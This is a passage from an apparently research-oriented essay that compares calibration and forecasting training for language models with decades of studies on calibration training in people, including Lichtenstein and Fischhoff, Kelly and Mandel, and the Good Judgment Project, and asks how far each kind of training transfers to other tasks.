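| Xiao and colleagues | Records of right and wrong answers | A new set of questions | Good ranking, but the scale needed correcting | Not applicable |
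| Baldelli and colleagues | Random numbers | Open-ended requests | Confidence not tested | Lower on grade-school maths for many models |
| Yin and colleagues | Maths, right answers only | Requests that need a missing tool | Confidence not tested, more invented tools | Higher on the maths it trained on |
| OpenForecaster-8B (Chandak and colleagues) | News forecasts | SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro | Better on all three | No general gain claimed |

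Calibration training on ordinary questions therefore carries over to other tasks at least as far as anyone has shown for training on forecasting. The evidence is also more detailed, because Damani and colleagues report AUROC as well as ECE, on three models and with two kinds of training question.

No study in the table trained matched models on forecasts and on ordinary questions, so it is unknown whether either kind of training works better. The closest comparison is between Damani and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues, who both started from Qwen3-8B and tested on SimpleQA and a version of GPQA. Their prompts and amounts of training differed, and their rewards differed slightly.

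A matched comparison would be cleanest if both sets of training questions came from the same newspapers, with one set about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and the other about events it may have read about. Any difference in calibration on science questions would then come from practice on questions whose answers the model couldn't remember.

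## Calibration and forecasting training in people

Advocates of forecasting training for models often point to human forecasters who became more accurate with training. In *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decisions, the Behavioural Insights Team argues that people can build calibration, like physical fitness, through habit, feedback and repetition. Experiments support this claim for the kind of question people practise on, but much less clearly for other kinds.

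### Practice on general-knowledge questions

Untrained people usually overestimate how much they know. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) summarises research in which people were right only about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to improve people's calibration with intensive practice. In each of the first experiment's 11 sessions, people gave probabilities for 200 answers, then received detailed feedback on their calibration but never the correct answers. Their calibration improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

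Such fast learning suggests that people learned something simple. Someone who finds out that only 75% of the answers they were 90% sure of are right can fix most of the problem by writing 75% instead. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues took this as a sign that people's trouble goes beyond turning a feeling of doubt into a number, since a better conversion should work wherever people use the same scale. That doesn't quite follow, because overconfidence depends on difficulty, so a fixed conversion also fails when the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

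Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in a follow-up, *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (1980). Three to twelve months after the training, 15 of the trained people answered 500 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants. Some of them had answered the same questions during training but had not been told the right answers. Twelve untrained people and eight experts also answered the 500 questions. The experts were Lichtenstein, Fischhoff, and other psychologists and research assistants who knew the research on overconfidence.

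| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error (squared gap, lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Right when stating 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people had less than half the calibration error of the untrained ones, so the benefit seemed to last for months. All eight experts had overcorrected and were underconfident.

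The last row makes the trained group's result look less impressive, because their sensitivity was no better than the untrained group's. Sensitivity is the rise in confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy. A sensitivity of 0.30 means that a 24-point rise in accuracy comes with only a 7-point rise in confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called a question easy if the two cities' populations (or the two distances or dates) were far apart, and hard if they were close. Overall, people got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

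The trained group's confidence would have matched its accuracy on a test where it got about 63% right, and its last training session and the new test were both close to that level. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suggest that the trained people may have seemed better calibrated only because the new test happened to be about as hard as their training. A model that has learned to state lower confidence everywhere would be a similar case. The experts were more sensitive to difficulty, but they also knew more of the answers, and nobody measured them before they began studying calibration.

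Feedback seems to improve people's calibration, but not their discrimination, which is how well their forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on their calibration improved it. In another experiment, feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Information about the subject improved discrimination but made people more overconfident.

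Koriat and colleagues asked 200 volunteers to write down a reason for their answer, a reason against it, or one of each before they said how confident they were. Writing a reason against it improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people already think of those, and writing both helped only slightly. The improvement came while people were following the instruction, so it doesn't show that they would later do this unprompted.

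### Trivia practice and forecasts that matter

Douglas Hubbard sells calibration training that uses general-knowledge questions. He reports that 80% of the more than 1,000 people his company has trained reached perfect calibration on trivia within a few hours, and he claims that the training also predicts success at real forecasts. The forum post *Does "calibrated probability assessment" training work?* reports that when Hubbard was asked for published evidence that trivia practice helps with other questions, he recommended his own book, a Wikipedia page that cites it, and the book *Superforecasting*.

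These figures come from someone who sells the training, and "perfect calibration" can be a loose standard. Hubbard's online course tells trainees that they are not yet calibrated if their expected score on 20 true/false questions is more than two away from their actual score. Someone who expects 17 right answers but has only a 75% chance on each question is overconfident by ten percentage points, yet would still land within two about 61% of the time. A perfectly calibrated person who expected 15 would do so about 81% of the time, so a single short test can't reliably tell the two people apart. It isn't clear whether Hubbard's 80% uses this standard.

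Kelly and Mandel (2024) independently tested the course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The course usually takes three to four hours and teaches explicit techniques as well as giving feedback. In one technique, trainees imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel whose chance of winning $1,000 equals their stated confidence. If they prefer to bet on their answer, their stated confidence is too low. In another, they assume their answer is wrong and explain why.

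Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and much better calibrated after it. On the true/false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more.

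Averaged over both tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.21 to 0.01, but the final gap was small because overconfidence on one task cancelled out underconfidence on the other. People who improved more on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence without making them better at judging what they knew. The study had no control group, though this would matter more if calibration had improved on both tasks. Kelly and Mandel say it was fortunate that the two tasks started with opposite biases, because the course would have appeared highly effective if they had tested only the range task.

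Rieber, who reviewed the research for intelligence analysts in 2004, made calibration feedback his first recommendation and cited studies with both short-term and long-term gains. In a well-known example, Royal Dutch Shell's geologists reportedly became well calibrated about which sites would produce oil after practising on past drilling cases rather than trivia. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also very well calibrated, and all of them get quick feedback on their judgments in that activity. These cases are good evidence for practising on the questions that matter, but they provide little evidence about whether practising on trivia would work as well.

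In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration training on general-knowledge questions carried over to petroleum questions. They asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right number. After a first set of general-knowledge questions, 25 of them received a chart of their own calibration and advice to give wider ranges. In this group, the share of ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to about 60% on new general-knowledge questions. On petroleum questions, the share was 50%, about the same as in the group without feedback.

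The feedback group had started slightly lower than the other group, so 50% was still an improvement on its first test. Babadimas and colleagues therefore leave open whether about half of the gain carried over or none did. More than half of the participants had already learned about calibration before the experiment, but they were no better calibrated than the rest, which suggests the benefits of training may not last. Babadimas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which general-knowledge training made people less overconfident about eyewitness memories but did not improve their calibration or discrimination.

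Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) report a more positive result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of their training modestly improved the students' calibration and accuracy and reduced their overconfidence. They call the study exploratory, and they compared students who were similar on other characteristics, which gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

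Training on one kind of question can therefore help with another if people are overconfident about both. This is useful in practice because people are often overconfident. But the improvement isn't evidence of a general skill, which should also raise people's confidence where it is too low.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a tournament to forecast world events. The US intelligence community sponsored the tournament and scored every team on the same measure. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters in the tournament to different conditions to test the effects of training, working in teams, and tracking (grouping the best forecasters together).

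The training took less than an hour a year, according to *Better forecasting*, Collins's teaching notes on the project. Some forecasters learned to reason with probabilities, and others learned to work through scenarios. The scenario group was told to check that their probabilities for all the options added up to 100%, question their assumptions, and consider the best and worst cases.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results, in which forecasters given probability training had Brier scores 6% to 11% lower (better) than the control group's. Part of this benefit was better calibration. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy. According to Kelly and Mandel's summary, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that the training improved calibration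 by reducing overconfidence.

Very little training produced a consistent gain, but a smaller one than the fame of the project's "superforecasters" might suggest. The superforecasters were the most accurate participants, so their record shows how good the best forecasters can be, not how much training would help a typical person. Chang and colleagues also did not isolate which part of the training worked. The training and the scored questions were both about forecasting, so the gain doesn't show that the forecasters became better calibrated about anything else.

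### Forecasting and political attitudes

Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2018) argue in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* that forecasting might also change how people think about matters that nobody scores. People tend to express political opinions in all-or-nothing terms, for example that a president will start a ruinous trade war, or that the same president will save factory workers from disaster. A tournament makes them turn such opinions into probabilities and then shows them how accurate they were. According to the paper, this rewards people for changing their minds when the facts change, so opposing sides should move closer together.

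If so, it would be the nearest human parallel to a model that learns better habits of reasoning from forecasting. But more moderate opinions are not necessarily more accurate, since someone who starts with a well-supported view can become less accurate by moderating it. A test of transfer would have to check whether people's new opinions fit the evidence better, as well as whether they became more moderate. Most research has focused on finding the best forecasters. Newer work, such as *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, examines how tournaments affect the people who take part, including how they update their beliefs and how they feel about political opponents.

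### How far the comparison with models goes

OpenForecaster-8B got far more practice than the people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longer program, who made 2,200 judgments and got feedback 11 times. The model went through about 54,000 questions five times, with eight responses per question, for a total of about two million scored responses. People did almost all of their learning in the first 200 judgments, but that is no reason to expect a model to stop improving that early.

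Forecasting training also gives people explicit rules. Someone who reads that probabilities must add up to 100% can apply the rule to any subject right away. A model trained on outcomes has to discover such rules from its rewards, and OpenForecaster-8B became less consistent in following this one. The Good Judgment Project therefore supports teaching people how to forecast, but it is weak evidence that scoring a model's forecasts would teach it the same things.

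Transfer may also work differently in models than in people. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that their students didn't recognise that a lesson from trivia applied to petroleum engineering. Training a model changes weights that it uses for every task, so a habit could spread to other tasks without the model recognising that it applies, even where it isn't useful. Damani and colleagues' models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones on subjects they hadn't practised. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained showed no such gain in their sensitivity to difficulty, so the human results shouldn't be read as a limit on what models can learn.

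Most of the human experiments train people on general knowledge and test them on specialist questions or forecasts. With language models, the hope is that practice on forecasts will improve answers to general-knowledge questions, but a skill that transfers in one direction may not transfer in the other.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that forecasters who don't learn outcomes as they go can expect to be calibrated only if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events that all depend on the same candidate winning an election. Either all twenty will happen or none will, so the observed frequency will be 100% or 0% even if 70% was the right forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. News questions often share a cause like this, while trivia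 questions rarely do. The same difficulty applies to models. OpenForecaster-8B's training questions cover only about 16 months of news, so some of what it learned about how confident to be may reflect how a few large events turned out.
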